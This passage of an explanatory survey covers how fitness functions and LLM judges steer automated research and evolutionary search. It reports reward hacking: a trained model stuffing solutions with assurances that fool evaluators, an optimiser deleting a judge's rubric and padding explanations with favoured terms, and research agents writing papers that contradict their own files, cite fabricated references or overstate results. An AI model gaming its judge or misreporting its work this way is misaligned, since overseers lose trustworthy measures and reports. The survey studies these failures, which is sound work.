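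They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose the five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and all give another answer 5.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 5.8. The second has the higher minimum, and with a penalty weight of 0.5 it also has the higher variance-penalized score, 5.5 to 4.5.

Coste and colleagues then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each question. By the true score, the ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with wrong ones. With wrong labels, strong selection on the mean eventually lowered the true score, but selection using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. When they trained a language model on the scores, these two rules reduced the decline in the true score but prevented it only when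 combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained mostly on human preferences. They built some ensembles from networks that shared their pretraining (the initial training on general text) and others from networks pretrained separately. When the task was summarising online posts, a larger reward model scored the summary selected by a single reward model higher than one from the original model in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining selected the summary, and to 90% when the ensemble's networks were pretrained separately.

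Before optimisation, the reward models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two models that were pretrained separately disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Optimisation moved outputs away from the data on which the models agreed, so errors that ordinary tests didn't reveal began to matter.

All five members of even the most diverse ensembles shared other errors. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became short and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the outputs were far from the reward models' training data. Using models from different companies may not solve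 this, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

A newer experiment did mix developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with known answers. When training went on much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

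The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Showing the evaluator the correct answers to some of the questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw answers to 10% of the questions and declined only slightly at 1%, so even a few correct answers helped more than three extra evaluators. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's theorem, since a known answer is an outside measure that can expose an error the evaluators share. A research system could similarly run a reliable but compute-intensive test on a small share of its designs, though testing even 1% of new neural network architectures may take a lot of compute.

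The members of an ensemble are all supposed to measure the same thing. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) instead studied composites of rule-based rewards that measure different things. For each component, they looked for a proxy point, the level beyond which raising it no longer improves the true result. Because the components are correlated, the proxy point of one depends on the others, so researchers can't reliably find it by optimising that component alone.

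Training is then meant to bring each component to its proxy point and no further. The usual method is Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts a component's weight depending on whether the component is below or above its target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts this method to a single learned reward model. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and uses the most conservative result. Finding proxy points requires some measure of the true goal, so this method also depends on information from outside the composite.

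### Consensus among 42 objectives

Zhang and colleagues' system is the closest of these examples to automated research on architectures, because it searches for new programs. The programs solve logic puzzles known as 3-SAT, in which every variable must be set to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. A program may be fast on small puzzles but too slow to be useful on large ones, and testing on large puzzles takes a lot of computation, so the choice of fitness function matters a lot.

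To weight the 42 rankings, the system computes Kendall's τ for every pair of objectives. This is the share of design pairs that both objectives put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. An objective's weight, before the reduction for age, is its median τ with the others, or zero if that median is negative. A language model called the meta-agent can adjust these weights.

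The researchers' own objective fits a power-law curve and an exponential curve to a program's results across puzzle sizes. It then predicts how much computation a 2,000-variable puzzle would take, giving more weight to the curve that fits better. Design 247 ranked 2nd under this objective, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. Its results on small puzzles fit a power law almost perfectly, so the exponential curve had almost no influence and the predicted computation was very low. Design 340, which had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, ranked 6th. The consensus ranking dropped design 247 to 172nd because many of the later objectives reward results on large puzzles.

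Zhang and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability to reward hacking, but nobody has shown that design 247 is bad. Its high rank rested on extrapolation, and a simple rule that ranks designs only on sizes they have solved would also have demoted it.

The researchers compared the searches by the largest puzzle size at which a program solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed budget. Every search started from a program for which that size was 453 variables.

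| Fitness function | After 56 new designs | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 |
| Researchers' objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Researchers' objective, second run | 640 | 640 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 |

The first four searches each produced 166 new designs, and the last produced 62. The last objective led to no progress because programs soon solve nearly all puzzles of that size, after which the score can't rise. Zhang and colleagues chose it for comparison because they expected this flaw.

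The two runs with the researchers' objective differ fourfold, so one run of each consensus version isn't enough to tell which fitness function is better or whether the meta-agent helps. An earlier, larger campaign with the consensus reached 1,810, but it combined designs from several separate searches. The consensus may make results more predictable, but finding out would take many more runs.

The authors warn of an "echo chamber", a majority that shares a mistake, and their own search may contain one. A group of 23 closely correlated objectives holds 74% of the weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. These objectives may agree because they share an error or because they all measure something useful. There is reason to suspect related errors, because one language model wrote nearly all the objectives and had access to the researchers' own. The consensus ranking has a correlation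 of 0.96 with the ranking by the researchers' objective, so it serves more to correct the ranking of a few designs than to provide an independent opinion.

The 42 objectives also share a limitation that no weighting could fix, because they all use results from the same kind of puzzle. On new puzzles of this kind with 2,560 variables, design 340 needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the tuned version of the starting program solved fewer than half of them within 25 million steps. On a different kind of hard puzzle, with 640 variables, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned starting program needed 71,000. On an easier set, design 340 was faster again. If the goal is a program that solves hard puzzles in general, all 42 objectives omitted part of it.

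None of them penalised long code or a large number of settings either. Design 340 has 19 settings, compared with 7 in the starting program, and its main addition multiplies five factors. Zhang and colleagues found that they could remove either of two factors without reducing the size of the largest problem the program could solve, although it then needed 15 to 19% more steps at 1,810 variables.

One of its ancestors had accumulated 24 settings. The language model then discarded most of that complexity and returned to a version with 13. The largest solvable size fell to 640, from 1,280 in earlier ancestors, but later designs built on the simpler version eventually reached 1,810. In this one lineage, simplification came before the best results even though the fitness function didn't reward it. A search that kept only the current best performer would have discarded the simpler version.

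## A language model as judge of quality

A short script can count the lines and settings in a program, but no simple formula measures whether code is well organised or an idea is original. Designers who want a fitness function to reward such qualities usually use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade each candidate.

### From a rubric to a number

The designer writes a rubric, which lists the qualities to grade and describes what each grade means. The system puts the rubric and a candidate into one prompt, and the model replies with a grade, usually with reasons. Ordinary code then extracts the grade and converts it to the scale of the fitness function.

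*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops in which a language model rewrites prompts and the system keeps whichever version scores best. One loop was meant to bring a code-quality judge's grades closer to reference grades on a five-point scale. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained grades in the expected form, so the code that read them filled in a 3 each time. Since 3 is close to the average human grade, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop kept the prompt without a rubric.

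The order of the reply also matters, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends only on the text before it. If the grade comes first, the reasons can't influence it, and the model may just justify the grade it has already written. Wahi tested this on 54 code directories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not increase exact matches with the reference grades, but asking for the reasons before the grade, with the same rubric, raised them from 42.6% to 51.9%.

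This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Matches rose from 23 to 28, but the original rubric already had 25. Senior engineers graded only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them graded the other 39. Still, asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort.

A judge can also pick the better of two candidates, which doesn't require a stable scale. But some models favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) therefore shows each pair in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the judge picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. One small model scored 5.3%, so unless many of its replies were unreadable, it must have chosen mostly by position.

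The grade also depends on what the prompt contains. A judge given only the code must predict what the code will do. If the prompt includes test results, as in ASI-ARCH, the grade may simply reflect those results. If the judge has only the designer's explanation, better writing alone can raise the grade.

### Why a consistent bias is worse than noise

Suppose design A deserves a 7 and design B a 6.5. One judge has no systematic preferences, but its grades vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. It wrongly ranks B higher 36% of the time, which falls to 14% if it grades each design nine times and averages the results. A second judge always gives the same design the same grade, but it adds a point for thorough comments, which only B has. It always ranks B higher, and averaging repeated grades doesn't change that.

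The difference between the two judges grows over many rounds. A lucky grade helps only one candidate, because its descendants are graded again with new errors. Comments, however, pass from parent to child, and a language model can easily add them to any program. A fixed bonus for comments eventually stops affecting selection, because every surviving candidate has it. A preference does more damage if it has no upper limit or if it offsets real defects.

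Leniency alone doesn't distort a ranking. A judge that gives every design one point too many still puts them in the right order, though it will let too many past a fixed threshold. Wahi's judge was lenient in a less harmless way, because it rewarded tidy surfaces:

- A backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1.
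- A user-interface component never closed its event subscriptions, so memory use kept growing. The judge gave it 4 and the expert gave it 2.
- A library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. In the third, the judge found the relevant code but misunderstood its effect, which suggests why more careful instructions might not help. In the rubric experiment, rules that capped the grade for memory leaks and unclosed subscriptions didn't raise overall agreement.

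A search can find such preferences without being told what they are. In one of Wahi's loops for reviewing legal documents, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at identifying defects.

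### Agreement with static checks and other judges

Static checks inspect code without running it, for example to find a module that imports another it should not use. They give an independent measure of some parts of architectural quality. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) compared them with an LLM judge on 90 programs. Six language models each built the same task-management program three times from each of five architecture descriptions, which contained the same rules in different formats. One rule required the program's services to communicate only through an event bus, a shared channel on which one service announces an event and others react.

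Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every program from 1 to 10 on four qualities, without knowing which description the builder had used. Its architecture grades had a correlation of only 0.15 with the static compliance score. GPT-5 graded some of the same programs, and its correlation was also 0.15. Both judges did better on completeness, where the check counted how many of the 25 required web routes existed. The correlation there was 0.63 for Sonnet and 0.85 for GPT-5.

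The static score had problems of its own, so it can't establish that the judges are unable to assess architecture. For 21 of the 30 combinations of model and description, average compliance was at least 97%, which left little variation for any grade to track. Canedo also had Sonnet build three programs from a prompt that described the features but no architecture. None had an event bus, and the judge gave them an average of 3 for architecture, but their compliance score was 96.8%.

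In 11 of the 90 programs, the check found no violations but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10 for following the rules. It flagged, for instance, services that reached each other by routes an import check can't detect. Conversely, the judge gave one program a perfect 10 for rule-following even though it contained a forbidden import. Because the two methods miss different faults, designers should use both where resources allow.

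Canedo had GPT-5 regrade 30 programs, and its overall grades agreed moderately with the original judge's (a correlation of 0.47). GPT-5's grades were 0.42 points higher on average, but the breakdown by vendor, which covers 28 programs, implies a gap of about 0.9 points. If the 30-program figures count two unreadable GPT-5 replies as zeros, that would explain the smaller gap, and it would probably also have lowered the correlation.

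Canedo used the same regrading to look for same-family bias, the tendency of a model to favour code written by models from its own company. This bias matters when the same company's models both write and judge the candidates in a search.

| Who built the program | Programs | Sonnet's average grade | GPT-5's average grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models | 10 | 7.55 | 8.22 | 0.67 |
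| OpenAI models | 8 | 6.94 | 7.94 | 1.00 |
| Google models | 10 | 6.60 | 7.67 | 1.08 |

Canedo concludes that there is no same-family bias, because GPT-5 scores every company's programs more generously. This seems right for GPT-5, which is no more generous to OpenAI's programs than to Google's. The conclusion is less certain for Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The gap between the two models' scores is smallest in the first row, as it would be if Sonnet favoured Anthropic's programs by a third of a point, but with eight to ten programs per company, chance could also produce that pattern.

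Language models can agree with human judges more closely on easier material. Canedo cites a study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in which a language model agreed with human experts 85% of the time when judging chatbot answers. Chatbot answers are easier to judge than software architecture because grading them rarely requires predicting how software will behave under load.

### Papers judged without their code

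Research papers allow a more direct test of what a judge misses when it relies on the designer's own account. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each carry out three projects, from idea to finished paper, on each of 13 computer science topics. Two kinds of automated reviewer graded the 117 papers on the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

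The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave the papers from Claude Code an average score of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the team estimated for human submissions to ICLR in 2025. The three coding agents themselves also reviewed the papers, and could inspect the code, logs and result files as well as the manuscript. Almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold in these reviews. People on the team checked each paper's numbers against the files and looked up its references.

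| Agent | Manuscript-only score | Change when reviewers had the files | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

Codex's papers were by far the most faithful to their files, and their scores fell the least. When the judge could see the files, Codex's average score was nearly equal to Claude Code's.

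The two reviews used different reviewers and instructions, so some of the drop may come from stricter grading. But stricter grading alone wouldn't explain why the reviews disagreed about which topics the agents did better on. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on topics that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on topics that don't. The reviewers with access to the files scored both agents lower on the topics that need graphics processors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

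The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at ranking papers written by humans. The team had it score 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.52 points when humans reviewed them, but by only 0.25 when the automated reviewer did. If the automated scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A search that used this score would mostly select for something other than what ICLR's reviewers valued.

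A language model is less strict than a person, even with access to the files. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, both kinds of automated reviewer were too generous to the agents' papers. For example, both gave credit for honesty about negative results, which the human reviewers didn't count as a strength. The team considers none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

Newer systems still overstate their results. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and that the agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. A judge that had only the write-ups would have had little chance of noticing.

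Outside reviewers often lack the records they would need to look further. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A judge inside the loop doesn't have this problem, because the system can include its own logs in the prompt.

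### Code that maintainers would merge

When the maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change (add it to the official code), they apply a human standard that covers much of what people mean by architectural quality in software. They consider whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

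METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this standard with automatic tests. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five language models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

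The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for poor style, but others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. A language model that judges whether a change should be merged therefore has to find bugs as well as untidy code.

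The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR notes that later ones might do better.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may be too strict for a benchmark because its developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of them.

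Merge decisions are too slow and expensive to score thousands of candidates. They are better suited to a held-out check on a few finished designs, or to testing how far an LLM judge can be trusted. The 68% also limits how well an LLM judge can be expected to do, since the judge can't match maintainers' decisions more consistently than maintainers do.

### Judges trained on scientists' preferences

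The judges described so far were general-purpose models given a rubric. Researchers can instead train a judge on choices that scientists have made, such as which papers to cite. Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and publication dates, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

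Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6%. The trained model reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data. It also picked the ICLR submission with the better review scores in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8%, although it was trained only on citations. The improvement remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher or covered very similar topics, so the judge wasn't just recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects.

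This is good evidence that a model can learn what scientists tend to value. It doesn't yet show that the model can find errors, because an abstract reporting fabricated results may look the same as an honest one. The accuracy figures also come from papers that people wrote for other people, before anyone was optimising for this judge.

Tong and colleagues trained language models to propose research ideas. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge compared the ideas in pairs and rewarded those that won most often. In a vote by three other language models, the larger trained model's ideas beat those of its original version 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the judge had learned about citations, and may come from learning to write ideas that language models rate highly. The three voting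 models may have the same biases as the training judge. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments.

### Where the judge enters the search

When the judge's grade is the whole score, the search constantly favors whatever raises that grade. This eventually made accuracy collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, though ASI-Evolve's text-cleaning search produced real gains. Making the grade one part of a sum weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

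Wahi gives the judge a narrower role, letting it veto a change but not accept one on its own. A proposed change must first pass mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits and a test that the prompt still produces output in the right form. If the judge then approves the change, the system applies it, measures performance again, and reverses it if the pass rate on the training cases has dropped. A judge that is too generous does less harm this way, because its approval isn't enough to keep a change.

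In about fifty rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were reversals after a drop in measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so under Wahi's rule the judge must have approved all six. These reversals are a useful record of how often a judge's approval was wrong, but Wahi didn't run the loops without the checks for comparison. The count also includes the deleted rubric, though according to another passage only a human audit caught it. The rule doesn't remove all pressure on the judge, because the model that proposes changes gets up to three attempts and receives the judge's objections each time.

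Another option is to use the judge's written criticism but not its score. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that recommend products. A language model plays various customers and complains about the recommendations, for instance that they are too expensive or all alike. A diagnostic tool measures the program's inner workings, and the coding model uses the complaints and measurements to plan its next edit. The search maximises a separate score, which measures how well the program ranks items that real customers chose. An unfounded complaint may waste a round, but satisfying it does not in itself raise the program's score.

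The team tested this by adding one source of feedback at a time, starting from the same recommender. The scores are NDCG on real choices that the search had not used, and higher is better:

| Feedback to the coding model | CDs | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.361 | 0.251 |
| Score and simulated customers | 0.375 | 0.257 |
| Score, simulated customers and diagnostic tool | 0.379 | 0.258 |
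| The same, with a diagnostic tool that evolves too | 0.387 | 0.260 |

The gains are modest, but no language model was used to measure them. This makes written criticism the best-supported use of a judge during a search, though no study mentioned here ran the same search with the judge's grade in the fitness function for comparison.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the quality of the evolved code, but only after the search, so the search could not optimise the programs for their grades. The judges' ordinary biases could still affect the grades. GPT-5 had written the code for every system in the comparison, and one of the four criteria was personalisation, which the simulated customers encourage.

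Even so, the grades contained information that the performance scores lacked. When the team removed the step where the system reads research papers and plans its edits, performance on the two product categories stayed about the same, but the grade for clear, interpretable logic fell from 7.5 to 5.0 and the grade for creativity from 8.0 to 6.5. Someone choosing between two finished programs with nearly equal performance could reasonably use those grades to decide which code to read first.

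## Simplicity, modularity and novelty in evolutionary search

Running the ASI-ARCH search without the judge would have taken too much computing, so the team never did it. Evolutionary searches over small programs and networks need so little computing that researchers can run them dozens of times with a second criterion and dozens of times without it. Researchers have studied program size, wiring, novelty and software structure this way, and the second criterion helped in some cases and ruined the search in others.

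### Programs that grow for no gain

Genetic programming is an older way of evolving programs that doesn't use a language model. It usually stores a program as a tree whose nodes are operations, variables and constants. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one.

After some generations, the programs often start to grow quickly while their fitness hardly improves. Researchers call this bloat. It can continue after the search has found a perfect program, and some populations have grown until they hit a limit of a million nodes. Large programs are slow to run and hard to read, and they may do worse on new data.

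There is no single accepted explanation. According to one theory, long programs with a given fitness outnumber short ones, so a search that moves randomly among them mostly finds long ones. According to another, crossover produces many tiny programs that can't solve anything, and selection removes them, so the survivors are larger than average.

A longer program isn't necessarily bloated, since a harder task may need more code. The mathematical programs that Pelleriti and colleagues traced grew by a third, but their scores also rose.

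### Charging for each node

The most common remedy is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a charge for size:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

The constant c is an exchange rate between fitness and nodes. Suppose fitness is the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions, and three programs compete:

| Program | Correct | Nodes | Adjusted, c = 0.001 | Adjusted, c = 0.02 | Adjusted, c = 1 |
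|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50 | 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49 |
| Compact | 80 | 50 | 79.95 | 79.0 | 30 |
| Bloated | 82 | 1,000 | 81.0 | 62.0 | −918 |

The bloated program still scores highest under the smallest penalty, while the largest penalty favors a program whose output doesn't depend on the question. The middle value selects the compact program, but it would also reject a 600-node program that answers 90% of questions correctly, because that program scores 78. Real runs also fail at both extremes, and a value that works for one problem may not work for another, so people usually find c by trial and error.

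Poli and McPhee, in *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy*, show how to set it during the run instead. In their model, the average size grows when larger programs tend to have higher adjusted fitness, that is, when the covariance of the two is positive. That covariance equals Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size), so it is zero when

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

The coefficient c is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from size. If each extra node is currently associated with 0.02 more points, c is 0.02, and a program gains an advantage only if it scores better than is typical for its size. The system recalculates c every generation. In runs of 500 generations on a standard logic problem, this kept the average size close to its starting value, with a little drift.

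The method controls program size but doesn't select for simplicity. If larger programs are less fit, c becomes negative and the formula rewards size. The designer still has to choose a target size.

A hard limit on size or depth avoids the exchange rate, but the result depends on how the system handles children that exceed the limit. Many systems replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents just under the limit have oversized children most often, so the system copies them most often and the population fills up with programs of nearly the maximum size. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero avoids this. A related method gives zero fitness to some longer-than-average programs, picked at random, and saves time by never running them.

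Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, added nine methods to a depth limit and tested them on four problems. Combining a depth limit and a size penalty generally worked better than using either alone. Luke and Panait had earlier proposed a form of strict priority that uses size only to break ties in fitness.

None of these methods guarantees that a program will work on new data. A short formula can still fit the noise in its training examples, and several studies found that controlling bloat did not always prevent this.

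### Collapse to the smallest program

Pareto selection also needs no exchange rate between objectives. *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods* (de Jong, Watson and Pollack, 2001) used it with three objectives: accuracy, small size and difference from other programs. The test problem was parity, in which a program has to determine whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a program that ignores one bit does no better than guessing.

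The search kept only undominated programs, so its populations were very small. It still solved the three-, four- and five-bit parity problems efficiently compared with earlier work, and it found what the team believes are the smallest possible solutions.

The diversity objective seemed essential. When de Jong and Pollack selected for accuracy and size alone in a 2003 follow-up paper, with crossover as the only source of new programs, the population quickly collapsed to single-node programs. Selection can reduce size by picking smaller programs already in the population, but more accurate programs must first be discovered. No program is smaller than a single node, so no other program can dominate the best single-node programs, and crossover between two of them can only produce more single-node programs.

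Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, investigated why they had never seen this collapse in their own work. They noticed that de Jong and Pollack had introduced mutation and diversity preservation in the same experiment, so either could have prevented the collapse. To separate the two, they tested mutation alone on six-bit parity and on four classification tasks, such as recognising liver disorders.

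With crossover alone, the population collapsed every time, in about ten generations with one type of crossover. When they also mutated every child, it never collapsed in dozens of repetitions, even without a diversity objective. Further experiments showed why:

- Mutating only the top node of the tree was enough to prevent collapse. A single-node program has only a top node, so mutation always turned it into something larger.
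- Mutating any node except the top one did not prevent collapse.
- Mutating a quarter, half or three quarters of the children led to partial collapse.
- Banning programs below a minimum depth, without mutation, made the whole population collapse to exactly that depth.

This corrects de Jong and Pollack's remedy more than their diagnosis. Mutation can supply diversity too, and both pairs of researchers found that a search for accuracy and small size needs something that keeps producing larger programs. The last experiment also gives a reason not to patch a composite objective with a threshold, because the search just moved to the smallest programs the threshold allowed.

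With mutation, program sizes stabilized. Badran and Rockett attribute this to Pareto selection comparing programs with each other. A program with 40 nodes counts as small in a population of large programs, so the pressure toward small programs adapts to the current sizes, much as a recalculated c does.

Their results also suggest that small programs needn't be less accurate. On the liver data, they tried 56 combinations of settings. Depending on the combination, the average program in the final population had 3 to 426 nodes, and the average run took ten seconds to 15 minutes. The error on test data stayed between 24.5% and 28.6%, and they found no statistically significant differences. But they used only ten splits of one dataset per combination, so they could have missed a real difference of a few points. The error figures are also too low, because each comes from the program that did best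 on the test data.

Researchers are still working on combining size with diversity. *A Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Size Diversity for Symbolic Regression Problem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the combination to searches for formulas that fit data.

### Networks that pay for their connections

A second criterion can also improve performance. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) asked why biological networks such as brains are modular, meaning they consist of densely connected clusters with few links between them. Modular designs are easier to adapt, but that advantage comes later, and evolution selects for immediate benefits. The researchers suspected that modularity is a by-product of keeping connections short and few, which immediately saves material and energy.

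The experiments evolved small neural networks that look at four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as an object, and the network has to answer whether there is an object on both sides. Half of the trials selected networks only for their share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. The other half also selected for low connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. There were 50 trials of each kind, each with a population of 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations.

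The researchers used the Pareto method NSGA-II with one change. They considered performance more important than cost, so each comparison took cost into account with a probability of 25%.

They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. A higher Q means a more modular network, and they divided each network into the clusters that gave the highest Q. To test how fast networks adapted, they took networks that had reached perfect performance and changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

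| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks penalized for their connections performed the task better, even though selection put less weight on task performance. The researchers needed 110 trials with the penalty, and 320 without it, to collect 50 perfect networks for the first adaptation test.

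Clune and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer connections has fewer numbers to tune, and that a mutation in a modular network disturbs only one part. They also mapped which combinations of connection cost and modularity allow high performance. Networks with perfect performance appear all over the map, including where modularity is low, so selecting for performance alone does not push the search out of that region. Among perfect networks with a low connection cost, modularity rises as the cost falls.

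The control experiments rule out several other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't have the same effect, so adding a second objective is not enough alone. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not make the networks sparser or more modular. Counting the connections worked about as well as measuring their length. The benefit also remained when the researchers shuffled the input positions, so it did not depend on the left and right pixels being separated.

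### Why the connection cost held up

A computer can calculate the connection cost quickly and exactly from the network's wiring, without a judge's opinion. A network can lower it only by having fewer or shorter connections, which is what the researchers meant by a low cost. This component therefore has no error for the search to exploit, whereas a judge's grade does.

An exact measure can still lead to collapse, as the single-node programs show, and the network with the lowest connection cost has no connections at all. Clune and colleagues' search didn't collapse this way, and in an unchanging environment the results were similar even when every comparison included connection cost. Badran and Rockett's findings suggest that this was because new networks were produced by mutation, which could always add connections back. NSGA-II also favours designs in less crowded parts of the range of scores,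 so identical empty networks would have had trouble taking over.

The fitness function also left out Q and the speed of adaptation, the two things the researchers most wanted to learn about, so both served as held-out checks. If the search had rewarded Q directly, a high value would have been weaker evidence of useful structure. Even with the connection cost, Q rose on a task that has no natural parts because it requires information from all eight pixels at once.

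These networks had at most 23 nodes, and the main task had two halves. The new task in the adaptation test reused the same halves, which favours networks with a module for each half. The experiment doesn't show that a connection cost would help a large network on a task whose parts are unknown.

The main result has held up in other settings. Clune and colleagues got similar results on logic problems, and another group found that a connection cost also made computer chip designs modular. Clune and colleagues left the effect on adaptation outside their own tasks as a question for future work.

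*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that the same cost also produces hierarchy, with modules built from smaller modules. Hierarchy did not evolve without the cost, even when the task was hierarchical. Networks evolved with the cost performed better and adapted faster, and hierarchy improved adaptation even after the team accounted for modularity. Clune and Mouret were also on this team, so the result isn't a fully independent confirmation.

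### Searching for novelty

In these experiments, performance always remained one of the criteria. Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed it in *Abandoning Objectives*. They argue that a measure of progress can prevent a search from reaching the goal. Suppose a robot has to get through a maze, and its fitness is how close it ends up to the exit. If a wall separates the start from the exit, the robots that drive straight at the wall score best. Robots that begin the detour around it move away from the exit and score worse, so selection removes them.

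Novelty search instead rewards a robot for finishing where few others have finished. A robot's score is the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The exit does not affect selection, and the researchers only check whether any robot has reached it.

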